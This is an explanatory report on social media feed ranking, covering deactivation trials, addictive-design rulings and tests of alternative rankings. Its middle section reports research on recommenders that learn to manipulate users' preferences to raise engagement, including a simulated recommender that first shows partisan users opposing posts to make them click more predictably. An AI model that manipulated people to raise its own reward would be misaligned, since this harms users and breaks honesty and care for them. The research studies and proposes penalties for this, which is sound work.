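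In the longer 2020 experiment, women aged 18 to 24 gained the most from quitting Instagram. They improved by 0.111 SD, more than twice the estimate for any other group. The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, and the evidence that the four groups differed was only suggestive (p = 0.062). They also calculated that the effect of quitting Instagram on everyone aged 18 to 24 was about 17% as large as the national decline of 0.37 SD in that age group's mental health between 2008 and 2022. This does not mean that Instagram caused 17% of the decline, because one person quitting for five weeks is very different from a whole generation growing up with the app.

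Haidt could object to almost every trial that a teenager who quits alone may lose touch with friends who are still online, and does not regain a childhood spent outside with them. The results of Bursztyn and colleagues make this objection more plausible. Odgers could reply that an effect is very hard to disprove if no trial of individuals can detect it. Testing for such an effect requires changing whole groups at once. A study of 30 English schools by Victoria Goodyear and colleagues (2025) found no difference in wellbeing between pupils whose schools restricted phones and pupils whose schools did not. However, the restrictions were not associated with less phone or social media use over the whole day, so the study is better evidence about school rules than about social media. Orben is helping to lead a more direct test in Bradford, announced in January 2026, which aims to limit social media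 for 12- to 15-year-olds and to assign entire year groups together.

Haidt and his critics both accept that adolescent mental health has worsened in some countries and that some children come to serious harm online. They disagree about whether social media explains much of the national decline, and about how strong the evidence must be before governments restrict social media. Someone could reasonably support an age limit as a precaution while doubting Haidt's explanation of the decline.

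Neither answer would settle how much ranking matters, because users can lose sleep and compare themselves with prettier classmates without an algorithm. Instagram showed posts in chronological order until 2016, several years after the increase in depression began, so its feed ranking did not cause the start of that increase, even if Instagram contributed in other ways. Ranking could have become more important since then, as TikTok and its imitators filled feeds with videos from strangers.

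### Courts and regulators on addictive design

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube liable for harming the mental health of a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child, and awarded $6 million. The jury determined that Meta had designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their wellbeing, according to Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). The judge refused to overturn the verdict, as Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reported. Meta appealed in July, and ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reported YouTube's appeal a few days later.

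The woman's lawyers focused on features such as endless scroll, autoplay, notifications and beauty filters. They had a legal reason to do so, because American law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post. A lawsuit about harmful videos would probably have failed, but one about the app's design could reach a jury. The features that received the most attention in court are therefore not necessarily the most harmful.

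The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their services create and take reasonable steps to reduce them. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had failed to do either for infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and its personalised recommender. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) lists signs of compulsive use that TikTok had disregarded, including how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. The Commission also considered TikTok's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss.

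TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). If the final decision goes against TikTok, it could be fined up to 6% of the global turnover of its parent company, ByteDance. ByteDance reportedly hoped for turnover of as much as $186 billion in 2025, which would make the maximum fine about $11 billion.

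In July, the European Commission extended the case to Meta over the same four kinds of feature (*Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026). According to Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026), the Commission wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introduce real breaks and make its recommender "less engagement-oriented", but the legal basis for the decision is open to challenge.

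The Commission's finding most relevant to ranking, issued preliminarily on 6 November 2026, was that TikTok had not properly assessed or reduced the risk of "rabbit holes", in which someone who watches a few videos about sadness, isolation or body image receives more and more of them. TikTok's own risk assessments had identified some of the problems. Officials described the finding as the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender, according to *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026). By early December the Commission had announced no final decision in any of these design cases.

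Neither the verdict nor the European findings measure average harm. The jury had to decide whether two companies' negligence had harmed one person, and lawyers do not choose their clients at random. Instagram could have harmed the plaintiff badly even if most users were unaffected or better off. The European findings concern alleged breaches of a company's duties to assess and mitigate risks, as Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* A company could breach both duties without harming many people, and it could still do damage while meeting them.

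The legal cases do draw attention to people the experiments largely miss. None of the large deactivation experiments included children, and severe harm to a few people would barely change an average over thousands of adults. If a recommender repeatedly shows videos about self-harm to a depressed 14-year-old, ranking contributes more directly to the harm than it does to most others attributed to social media, because the user might never have searched for most of those videos. How often this happens and how much worse it makes those users would be among the most useful things for researchers to measure.

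The table sets each estimate beside what is known about the contribution of ranking.

| Outcome | Best estimate | Contribution of ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Adults' emotional state on Facebook | 0.060 SD better after five extra weeks away | Unknown; on X, ranking alone had no detectable effect on wellbeing |
| Adults' emotional state on Instagram | 0.041 SD better, not significant after correction | Unknown; people who quit moved to other apps, many with ranked feeds |
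| Emotional state of women aged 18–24 on Instagram | 0.111 SD better, from an unplanned comparison | Unknown; comparison with peers could explain it |
| College students' mental health when Facebook arrived, 2004–05 | 0.085 SD worse | None; Facebook had no news feed |
| Use caused by self-control problems | 31% of social media use | Probably some, but entangled with endless scroll, autoplay, notifications and habit |
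| Active users worse off because the platform exists | 64% for TikTok and 48% for Instagram, among students | Probably small; the trap depends mainly on peers |
| Adolescents' mental health | No agreed estimate | Unknown; the trials changed use, not ranking |
| Harm to vulnerable users from repeated videos about sadness or body image | No reliable estimate | Potentially large, because the recommender chooses the sequence |

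## Whether recommenders reshape the preferences they serve

When a teenager watches one sad video and TikTok follows it with twenty more, the recommender may simply have predicted what would hold that teenager's attention. But some AI researchers suspect that a system rewarded for engagement can also learn to change what people want, because some people are easier to keep clicking than others. A change in a user's wants caused by the recommendations themselves is called a preference shift. Of all the complaints about feeds, this one most resembles the fears about advanced AI, since a system that altered people to raise its own score would be reaching its goal in a way nobody chose.

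### Russell's claim and his evidence

The best-known version of this claim comes from Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019), a book about keeping control of advanced AI. Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, writes that the way to maximize clicks is "to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than to show people what they like. He says that people with extreme political views tend to click more predictably, and that the algorithm therefore learns to modify the user's mind. He lists the consequences as the resurgence of fascism, the dissolution of the social contract behind democracies and potentially the end of the European Union and NATO.

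In this passage, Russell claims that recommendations can change people, that extreme people are easier to predict, that algorithms already in use have learned to exploit both facts, and that the political results have been enormous. He offers no data for any of these claims. The passage's one endnote discusses which kinds of algorithm would behave this way. Russell writes that a simple model trained on past examples to predict clicks may not, unless a company combines it with A/B testing. Reinforcement learning will if the system keeps track of the user's state or history, and so will "bandit" algorithms, which try out options and favour those that have produced the highest reward. X's ranker is mostly a simple predictor, so by Russell's account the danger there would have to come from the A/B tests that staff use to choose between versions.

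Russell was more guarded in an interview for the World Economic Forum's *What is AI?* (2022). Asked whether algorithms are destroying society, he said "we actually don't know", because the companies don't share their data. He still said that algorithms have learned to manipulate people, "at least according to the mathematical models that we've built".

In *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, forum user zdgroff (2021) accepted that a sophisticated enough system would do what Russell describes but doubted that any system was doing it yet. zdgroff reasoned that making a person more predictable is hard, so the gain from it would be lost among noise and the much larger gain from showing people what they already want to click. A commenter, reallyeli, proposed a simpler explanation: extreme political content gets clicks today, so a system that maximizes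 clicks shows it, and people become more extreme as a result.

### Giving up a click now for more clicks later

Suppose a feed shows a person one video and then another, and each time it can choose a conspiracy video or a cooking video. The person has a 50% chance of clicking on a cooking video and a 30% chance of clicking on a conspiracy video. But seeing one conspiracy video changes the person, who then has a 90% chance of clicking on a second. These numbers are invented.

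| First video | Second video | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|
| B | B | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 |
| B | A | 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 |
| A | B | 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 |
| A | A | 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2 |

A myopic ranker, meaning one that chooses only for the next click, compares 0.5 with 0.3 and shows B. It then faces the same person with the same tastes and shows B again, for a total of 1.0. A ranker trained on the total learns that starting with A leads to 1.2. Engineers usually set how much the future counts with a discount factor, γ, which runs from 0 (ignore it) to 1 (count it fully). Starting with A pays when

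γ × (0.9 − 0.5) > 0.5 − 0.3

which means whenever γ is above 0.5. The myopic ranker has γ = 0, so it has no reason to make the sacrifice.

A myopic ranker can still end up in the same place. If it shows A once, by accident or to gather data, the person then has a 90% chance of clicking on A, and the ranker will keep showing it. If A had started with a 60% chance of a click, both rankers would have shown it at once, and the person would have changed just as much. *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, a paper by Facebook researchers, describes this loop for objectionable videos: the system shows them, gets positive feedback and shows more, and the user may come to seek them out. In *Evolution of Filter Bubbles and Polarization in News Recommendation* (2023), a simulation based on 40,000 annotated news articles, repeated use of a recommender polarized what people read, and an adjustment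 called calibration slowed the process but didn't stop it. The evidence of planning is therefore the first step, where the system passes over the video more likely to get a click, and not a feed full of extreme videos or a user who has grown to like them.

A/B testing can reintroduce that first step. Suppose a company tests two myopic rankers, one of which has a quirk that makes it show A too often. If the company compares total clicks per person over both recommendations, it will keep the quirky ranker, which gets 1.2 clicks to the other's 1.0. A test that stopped after the first recommendation would have picked the other one. Neither ranker optimizes for later clicks, and nobody at the company needs to know why the quirky one got more.

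zdgroff's doubt is about the size of the change. If seeing A raised later clicks by one percentage point instead of 40, the feed would need more than 20 further recommendations to recover the 0.2 clicks it gave up. Noise is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because a test with about 40,000 people in each group would usually detect a difference of one point, and large platforms have far more users than that. The harder task is to work out which of the thousands of posts a person saw last month caused the difference.

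### What simulated recommenders learn

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020), Krueger, Maharaj and Leike tested whether selection among systems can make them act for future reward even when each is designed to pursue only immediate reward. In one test, an agent repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate with its future self. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point in the current round and raises it by a full point in the next. The agent's objective counted only the current round, so it should never cooperate, and with ordinary training it almost never did. The researchers then trained many agents side by side and regularly replaced the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. In large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate, although each agent's objective still counted only the current round.

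Bandit-style learning sometimes failed the test without any such selection. In three of five runs, a simple trial-and-error learner that ignored the future still cooperated 80–90% of the time. Because it usually repeated its last move, its cooperative moves mostly followed other cooperative moves, and it credited each one with points the previous one had earned. A feed could make the same error by crediting a conspiracy video with clicks that last week's conspiracy videos made likely. This result gives Russell's endnote some support.

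Krueger and colleagues then built a simplified simulation of a news service. By design, putting an article at the top always raised interest in its topic among the type of user who saw it, and users grew more or less loyal depending on how much the top article interested them. Selection among 20 recommenders made their predictions accurate sooner. It also made the audience and its interests change faster, and made those interests change more overall. The extra change appeared only in recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, so in this setting the good predictors caused it. Rotating the recommenders among separate audiences, so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence, fixed the problem in the simple tests but not in the news service.

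The changing audience matters because a service can make its users more predictable without changing anyone's mind, by boring moderates until they leave. Experiments like the one on X would miss this effect because they pay people to keep using an assigned feed.

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) trained a system directly on long-run reward. They use the term "user tampering" for the danger that a recommender manipulates a user's opinions to increase long-term engagement. Their formal test compares the system with a hypothetical version trained the same way in a world where recommendations don't affect what people want. If the two would ever recommend different things in the same situation, the system is exploiting user tampering.

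In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a recommender makes 30 recommendations to a single user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The five simulated users range from "strong left" to "strong right". The strong-left user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on left-wing posts and a 10% chance each for centrist and right-wing posts. The simulation also includes a rule, loosely based on experiments with real social media users, that showing left- or right-wing users a post from the opposing side makes them more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a maximum chance of 75%.

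The recommender learned to work in stages. In roughly the first quarter of the session, it identified which side the user was on. In the second quarter, it mostly showed posts from the other side, which the user rarely clicked. In the second half, it showed posts from the user's own side, which the user now clicked more often. It did the same with partisan users who did not appear in training, but not with the centrist, since the rule gave it no way to change that user.

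These rules strongly favour tampering. Thirty left-wing posts would earn about 12 clicks from an unchanged strong-left user. If it took 16 right-wing posts to push that user to the maximum click rate of 75%, the recommender would collect 1.6 clicks on those and 10.5 on the remaining 14, slightly more in total. Yet a cruder system, which recommended at random for ten rounds and then stuck with whatever had done best, earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans take this as a reason for more concern, because training kept arriving at the manipulative strategy when a less manipulative one was nearly as good. It also means that a company could avoid the manipulative strategy while giving up little reward, at least in this toy world.

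Twitter's algorithm also showed left-leaning users more right-leaning posts than a chronological feed did, but the heavy weight it gave to replies is enough to explain this, because arguments generate replies immediately.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues (2022) compared myopic and long-run training on the same simulated users. Each user's tastes are a direction on a circle, and users in certain regions choose less randomly, which makes them more rewarding to serve. The researchers scored each ranker on engagement, on how much users would have valued the same items with their initial tastes, and on how much they would have valued them with the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations. They then trained new rankers whose reward included all three scores, which penalizes shifts away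 from either set of tastes.

| Ranker | Engagement | Value by initial tastes | Value by tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-run, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-run ranker got the most engagement by driving users into one small region, where they happily clicked on things they would not have wanted before. The myopic ranker pushed them the same way, but less far. The penalty largely prevented this shift. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight. It is about 8% compared with the ordinary myopic ranker, but 30% compared with the unpenalized long-run ranker. A platform already using the unpenalized ranker would be unlikely to consider that loss slight.

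No platform can observe its users' tastes directly, so the team also estimated them with a model trained only on records of what simulated users saw and chose. The estimates were too high for the unpenalized long-run ranker, putting the sum of its three scores at 8.91 when the true figure was 6.33, but they still placed it well below the penalized one. A company could therefore use this method to compare rankers before releasing them if real people are as easy to model as simulated ones, though Carroll and colleagues do not promise that they are.

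### Evidence from real users

All three simulations assume that recommendations change people's preferences. Carroll and colleagues also chose conditions under which a long-run ranker would act on its incentive to manipulate, and they write that nobody has yet measured how much of this manipulation happens in practice. The simulations show that training for long-run engagement can produce a recommender that shifts people's preferences, if those preferences are easy enough to shift and shifting them increases engagement. Experiments on people are needed to find out whether their preferences are that easy to shift.

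Short experiments suggest that recommenders do not reshape the preferences they serve. Liu and colleagues found that slanted YouTube recommendations had almost no effect on opinions, but their sessions averaged 23 minutes, whereas Russell's argument in the World Economic Forum interview depends on hundreds of small nudges a day for days on end. An earlier version of the study, *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023), notes that academic experiments can feasibly detect only effects above a certain size. The effect of a nudge too small to notice in one sitting could still add up over many days, or it could fade overnight.

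The seven-week experiment on X is a better test, but its result fits Russell's theory only in part. If the feed were making people predictable by making them extreme, we would expect left-wing users to move left and right-wing users to move right, but the researchers detected a conservative shift. Their explanation, that people kept following accounts the algorithm had introduced, doesn't require the ranker to plan. YouTube fits the theory even less well, at least since its 2019 overhaul. The study with bots found that it recommended milder videos than partisan viewers chose for themselves, which a system that benefited from keeping people extreme should not do.

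Some evidence points the other way. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) combines simulations with live experiments on hundreds of people, in which the rankings changed in response to what participants did. Most studies of slanted feeds lack that feedback. Rewarding engagement and personalization increased both extremism and polarization. However, these rankings simply promoted whatever was popular, so the finding supports reallyeli's explanation more than Russell's.

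None of these experiments measured whether users became easier to predict, which is central to Russell's claim. zdgroff suggested letting one group use a recommender and keeping another away from it, then putting both in the same environment and comparing how predictable they are. reallyeli replied that this would reveal nothing about why the algorithm behaved as it did, and proposed giving it a choice between an item likely to get a click and a less clickable one that polarizes the people who do click. These correspond to B and A in the example above. Only a platform, or researchers with access to its systems, could run this test on a live ranker.

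### How far deployed systems use long-run reward

Recommenders have traditionally been myopic, according to Carroll and colleagues, but by 2022 companies were increasingly optimizing for long-term engagement, usually with reinforcement learning. YouTube and Meta led some of this work and reported significant performance gains. A commenter on zdgroff's question pointed to a Facebook paper on using reinforcement learning to adjust notifications. Facebook chose a method that can plan ahead, but it is unclear from the paper whether a myopic one would have done as well. A system that decides whether to send someone a notification also has far less scope to change that person than one that chooses every post they see.

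X's published formula is myopic in form, but one of the responses it counts is following the author, which brings benefits over months. By giving follows a positive weight, staff can make the ranker account for some long-term effects even though it does no planning. Companies also test whole systems on how long people stay, as Twitter did. Long-run incentives can therefore influence a feed through the weights and the tests even where the model has none, and outsiders cannot tell how strong those incentives are on any large platform.

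Banning long-run objectives is a doubtful way to prevent manipulation. Although these objectives reward manipulation, they also penalize exhausting or disgusting users. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, a feed that keeps getting harder to put down eventually drives its users to quit. A ranker rewarded for users still being there next year is penalized when that happens, but one that optimizes only for immediate engagement is not.

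### Which changes count as wrong

A good feed changes its users to some extent. Russell told the World Economic Forum that even reading the *Financial Times* changes a person's preferences, and that nobody wants to remain a newborn baby forever. People generally approve of how university and travel change a person and disapprove of how cults do, but he knows of no good general rule that separates the two kinds of change. Users can't be relied on to complain, because someone whom a feed has turned into a neo-fascist, in his example, believes that the new opinions are correct and the old ones were a delusion. It is unclear whether a system meant to serve that person's preferences should serve the earlier ones or the later ones.

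Carroll and colleagues use two measures that show how hard it is to write such a rule down. The first compares people's tastes with the ones they started with, which treats all learning as damage and holds people to their guesses about things they have never tried. Russell gives the example of durian, which some people love and others find disgusting. He says he cannot know how he would react until he eats one. The second measure compares users with how they would have changed under random recommendations. This allows for some growth, but a random feed also influences people. It reflects whatever people upload, so if they upload mostly angry posts, a drift towards anger counts as natural. Carroll and colleagues present both measures as crude and use them only to flag shifts for closer inspection.

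Kasirzadeh and Evans raise a practical version of the same problem. A platform could reward its recommender according to a fixed model of each user's original interests, so that the recommender gains nothing by changing them. But a user who later became interested in politics independently would still see very little of it. To serve that user well, the system would have to distinguish the changes it caused from those it didn't, and both appear in its records as clicks.

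It is unclear what counts as a change of preference. zdgroff distinguished changing what people want from giving them information, such as introducing them to a channel they turn out to like. Another commenter, Ozzie Gooen, thought the line between the two was thin, and asked which side a disagreement about abortion would fall on. Someone who becomes a committed anarcho-capitalist after watching a series of videos has acquired both new arguments and new wants.

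One way around these difficulties is to judge how the system chose what to show instead of what preferences the user ended up with. Krueger and colleagues want a recommender to have no incentive to change people's preferences, which they distinguish from having an incentive to preserve them. Users could still change in response to good evidence or a good argument. This rule excludes the incentive that makes Russell's scenario sinister. But it would allow a myopic ranker to show a conspiracy video because the video gets clicks today, however much it changes the viewer.

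Some cases are easy to judge under almost any rule. If a feed leads a 14-year-old from sad songs to videos about self-harm, the child did not want those videos beforehand and is unlikely to be grateful for them later, so regulators can act without a theory of legitimate influence. Political conversion is much harder because the convert is grateful, and any official who calls the conversion illegitimate must first decide which opinions a person could have reached by fair means.

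## What happens when the ranking is changed

A company can change how its feed ranks posts by editing a few weights, but it is much harder to find a ranking that leaves people better off and that the company will keep. For years outsiders could test hardly any alternative rankings because they couldn't alter a live feed. They now use browser extensions that reorder a platform's posts before the user sees them.

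### How the alternatives score a post

Most proposed repairs keep the process of gathering, scoring and sorting posts, but put something other than engagement into the score. One option is to ask users. YouTube surveys some viewers about videos they have watched, and counts the time spent watching as "valued" only if they give the video four or five stars, according to a 2021 post by Cristos Goodrow, then one of its vice-presidents. Few people answer, so YouTube trains a model on the answers to predict how everyone else would have responded. A quality classifier works similarly, but is trained on the judgements of hired raters or experts.

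*What are you optimizing for?* (2021), which Stray co-wrote with Vendrov and Nixon, proposed going further and using the judgements people reach after learning about an issue and deliberating. An experiment at the University of Copenhagen shows why a quick survey may not be enough. Jason Burton and colleagues had 500 Americans vote on 72 short posts about six topics. They then asked 1,000 others what they believed about those topics before and after reading three of the posts. Posts approved by the reader's own political side left beliefs more polarized and less accurate than any other selection. Readers nevertheless rated these posts as more insightful, according to the university's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized*. A platform that ranked posts by how insightful readers found them would therefore have chosen the selection that left their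 beliefs least accurate.

Bridging means favouring content that people on opposing sides both value. X uses it in Community Notes, where volunteers write corrections to posts and other volunteers rate them. The system models each rating as

rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ

Here μ is the average rating and iᵤ is how generous this rater is. The terms fᵤ and fₙ place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, which the system infers from past ratings. The remaining term, iₙ, is the approval that shared viewpoints don't explain, and a note needs a high iₙ to appear. Suppose that 80% of raters lean right. One note pleases 90% of right-leaning raters and 10% of left-leaning raters, while a second note pleases 60% of each side. The partisan note wins on a simple average, by 74% to 60%. The formula attributes the gap between 90% and 10% to viewpoint and gives the partisan note the midpoint, 50%,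 so the second note wins.

Demoting hostile content requires a definition of hostility. *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023) took one from social scientists' measures of anti-democratic attitudes and turned it into a ranking objective. A later formula, which researchers tested in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge described below, combines demotion with bridging:

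score = bridging − ½ persuasion − ½ toxicity

The bridging term averages six classifier scores, for reasoning, personal stories, shared interests, compassion, respect and curiosity. "Persuasion" covers fearmongering, stereotyping and a combined score for scapegoating, moral outrage and alienation. "Toxicity" covers toxic language in general, insults, threats and attacks on someone's identity. In an example with invented scores, the caption of the friend's photograph gets 0.40 for bridging and 0.05 for each of the other two terms, for a total of 0.35. The stranger's taunt gets 0.20 for bridging, 0.50 for persuasion and 0.60 for toxicity, for a total of −0.35. The chance of a reply no longer affects their order, but the platform's own ranker still selects the posts to be reordered.

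A platform can also try to infer benefit from whether people come back. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, the reflective self decides whether to open the app, so return visits may carry information that scrolling time doesn't. *System-2 Recommenders* (2024), by Arpit Agarwal and colleagues, develops this idea by assuming that the impulse to return fades soon after a session, while the effect of real benefit lasts. On this assumption, someone who checks an app five times in an hour and then ignores it for a week was probably acting on impulse, while someone who returns every few days for months probably gets something from it. The assumption is doubtful when people return out of habit or because their friends are there, which is presumably why many of the students who wished TikTok did not exist kept returning to it.

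User controls let people choose what they see, through buttons such as "not interested", lists of topics or a menu of feeds. Ted Sanders complains that hardly anyone uses such tools, and they may also have little effect. In *Does This Button Work?* (2022), the Mozilla Foundation estimated that YouTube's dislike button prevented only 12% of unwanted recommendations, while "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43%.

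Tournesol, the non-profit that Hoang co-founded, ignores viewers' behaviour altogether. Its volunteers look at two YouTube videos and say which one deserves wider recommendation, and by how much. They can also compare the videos on criteria such as reliability and clarity. Software converts the comparisons into scores with a version of the Bradley–Terry model, which in its basic form is

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

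If A scores one point more than B, A should win 73% of their comparisons. If B also scores one point more than C, A should beat C 88% of the time, even if nobody has compared the two. Tournesol then combines the volunteers' scores, limiting how far any one person can move the result, because someone could otherwise promote a video with fake accounts or extreme ratings.

Tournesol is the most direct attempt to rank by considered judgement. But comparing videos takes effort, so its volunteers have covered only a tiny fraction of YouTube. They are also self-selected and largely French-speaking. Nobody appears to have run a trial of how following Tournesol's recommendations affects people.

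### Five rankings over six months

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* is the largest independent test of alternative rankings. Jonathan Stray, a researcher at the Berkeley centre for AI safety that Stuart Russell founded, ran it with about 40 collaborators. They recruited 9,386 American adults who used Facebook, Reddit or X on a computer, and randomly assigned each to the platforms' usual ranking or one of five alternatives. The alternatives ran on all three sites at once from autumn 2024, through the presidential election, until early 2025. Three won a competition judged by academics, and the organisers chose the other two.

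"Uprank Bridging" used only the first term of the formula above, and "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" used all three. "Diverse Approval" replaced posts about political and social issues with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. "Challenging Stereotypes" replaced the most political fifth of the feed, often with posts in which someone departed from their side's usual position, such as a Democratic politician opposing reparations for slavery. "Add News" inserted stories from 95 reliable outlets on topics the user already saw, and these stories made up at most 15% of the feed.

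The table gives each ranking's effects compared with the usual feeds. Polarization and experience are in standard deviations, time is in minutes per day, and bold marks results significant at the 5% level.

| Ranking | Polarization | Reported experience | Facebook | Reddit | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | −0.19 | 0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | **−0.042** | −0.016 | **−0.37** | **−0.22** | **0.48** |
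| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | **−0.064** | **−0.46** | −0.14 | **0.36** |
| Add News | **−0.044** | **−0.068** | **−0.38** | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | 0.06 | 0.01 | **−0.51** |

Across all five, an index of affective polarization fell by 0.027 SD. The index combines how warmly people feel towards each party's voters, on a 100-point scale, with how comfortable they would be having friends from each party. The gap in warmth between people's own side and the other shrank by 1.5 points from an average of about 40. Stray and colleagues compare this with a long-run American increase of about 0.6 points a year, so the change would undo roughly two and a half years of it. The 1.5-point drop is significant only at the 10% level on its own, and the result for the whole index is firmer. About half the change came from people feeling cooler towards their own side, which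 is less desirable than feeling warmer towards the other.

Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. Participants averaged only about 5.5 minutes a day on Facebook, 1.8 on Reddit and 3 on X in the browsers the researchers could observe, so use fell by around 7% on Facebook and 11% on Reddit, and rose by around 11% on X. The pooled figures for time are almost identical to those for the two bridging rankings alone. A plain average of the five rows gives a fall of 0.29 minutes on Facebook and 0.12 on Reddit, and a rise of only 0.13 on X. Stray admits in Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* that nobody knows why use rose on X.

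People also reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 SD. This was measured with an index of whether they had recently felt a meaningful connection on each site, learned something useful, seen something that affected them badly or seen something they considered bad for the world. Most of the decline came from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, perhaps because news is depressing or because the new posts displaced ones people cared about. Wellbeing, empathy for the other side and support for partisan violence did not change. Neither did knowledge of current events, even among people whose feeds had extra news. Trust in other people rose a little.

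The sample was 62% Democratic, and of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, only 3,739 answered the final survey. People dropped out at similar rates whichever feed they had, so the dropout probably didn't create the result. Among participants who had not used X before the trial, the fall in polarization was 0.015 SD and statistically indistinguishable from zero, so it is uncertain whether the rankings would work on Facebook and Reddit alone.

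### Demoting hostility on X and rebuilding a feed on Bluesky

The researchers had reason to expect some effect, because a shorter experiment on X had already found one. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; revised version published in *Science*, 2025) isolated one kind of post. A language model checked each political post for eight warning signs, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to working across party lines. Posts with at least four counted as polarizing. They made up 10.6% of participants' feeds in the summer of 2024, though the team had deliberately recruited people who saw some politics.

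For a week, the extension moved an average of 85 of these posts a day far down some people's feeds. These people ended up 2.11 points warmer towards the opposing party than a control group, on the same kind of 100-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). A separate experiment instead inserted about 11 polarizing posts a day that agreed with the reader's politics, and warmth fell by 2.48 points. The opposite treatments had opposite effects of similar size, which is good evidence that the posts themselves caused the change. Nearly three-quarters of participants noticed no difference on X, so they are unlikely to have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

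In surveys that appeared within the feed, people who saw fewer polarizing posts also rated their anger 5 points lower out of 100 and their sadness nearly 4 points lower. By the final survey, the researchers could detect no difference in emotions. People could still find the polarizing posts if they scrolled far enough. Chenyan Jia, one of the study's lead authors, told Northeastern University that the team chose not to remove any posts because of possible concerns about censorship.

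Reports differ on whether cleaner feeds reduced engagement on X. In the 2024 version, Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts, although people with cleaner feeds liked 4.15% of posts, compared with 4.96% in the control group. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, which covers the published version, reports that they spent less time on the platform and liked fewer posts. A small drop in engagement is therefore more likely than no drop.

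Extensions can mostly just reorder what a platform has already selected, but Bluesky, a smaller network that resembles Twitter, lets outsiders write a complete feed. William Brady and colleagues used this to compare three feeds in a 2026 *Nature* study. For eight weeks around the 2024 election, 2,000 American users saw a feed that maximized predicted engagement, a chronological feed or a "diversified extremity" feed. The third demoted people who post constantly and made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely.

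Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* reports that the engagement feed contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election and nearly 80% more after it. The engagement feed also made people think their network was more hostile to the other party. The diversified feed had less toxic and outraged content than the engagement feed. Its users judged more accurately how acceptable others found toxic posts, and after the election they enjoyed Bluesky more.

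That last result conflicts with the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, where people's experiences got worse, so the decline there may have come from particular designs. Otherwise the Bluesky results mostly concern what people saw and what they believed about others. The feeds did not significantly change how people posted, liked or shared. The chronological feed also did well, unlike the one on Facebook. Bluesky's users lean left and had chosen a network without a dominant engagement feed, so what suits them may not suit everyone on Instagram.

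### Why the effects are small

The trials changed only a little of what people saw. Participants in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge spent about eight and a half minutes a day on the altered feeds, although half of them reported using social media for more than an hour and a half a day. The extension did not work on phones, where most of that use takes place. Hostile posts are also a minority of most feeds. MediaCat's *Study* found that around 6% of Bluesky posts were toxic, so even a perfect filter would leave the rest in place.

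The experiment on X suggests that a platform-wide change would not have ten times the effect. Its participants averaged 44 minutes a day on X, several times as long as people in the later trial spent on all three sites combined, yet their feelings shifted by a similar amount. The two studies measured slightly different things, and both estimates are imprecise, but people's feelings about the other party seem to depend mostly on things no feed controls, such as what politicians do. The Meta experiments, which changed feeds for longer but did not target hostile posts, found no effect on polarization.

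Stray expects larger effects from full adoption for two further reasons. People who feel less hostile share less hostile material, which would improve their friends' feeds too. And if constructive posts reached more people, politicians and journalists would have a motive to write them. Neither could happen in a trial that changed only a few thousand feeds out of hundreds of millions. The effects would also last as long as the new ranking stayed in place. One-time depolarizing exercises, such as taking a quiz, narrow the gap in warmth by an average of 5.4 points, but the benefit wears off.

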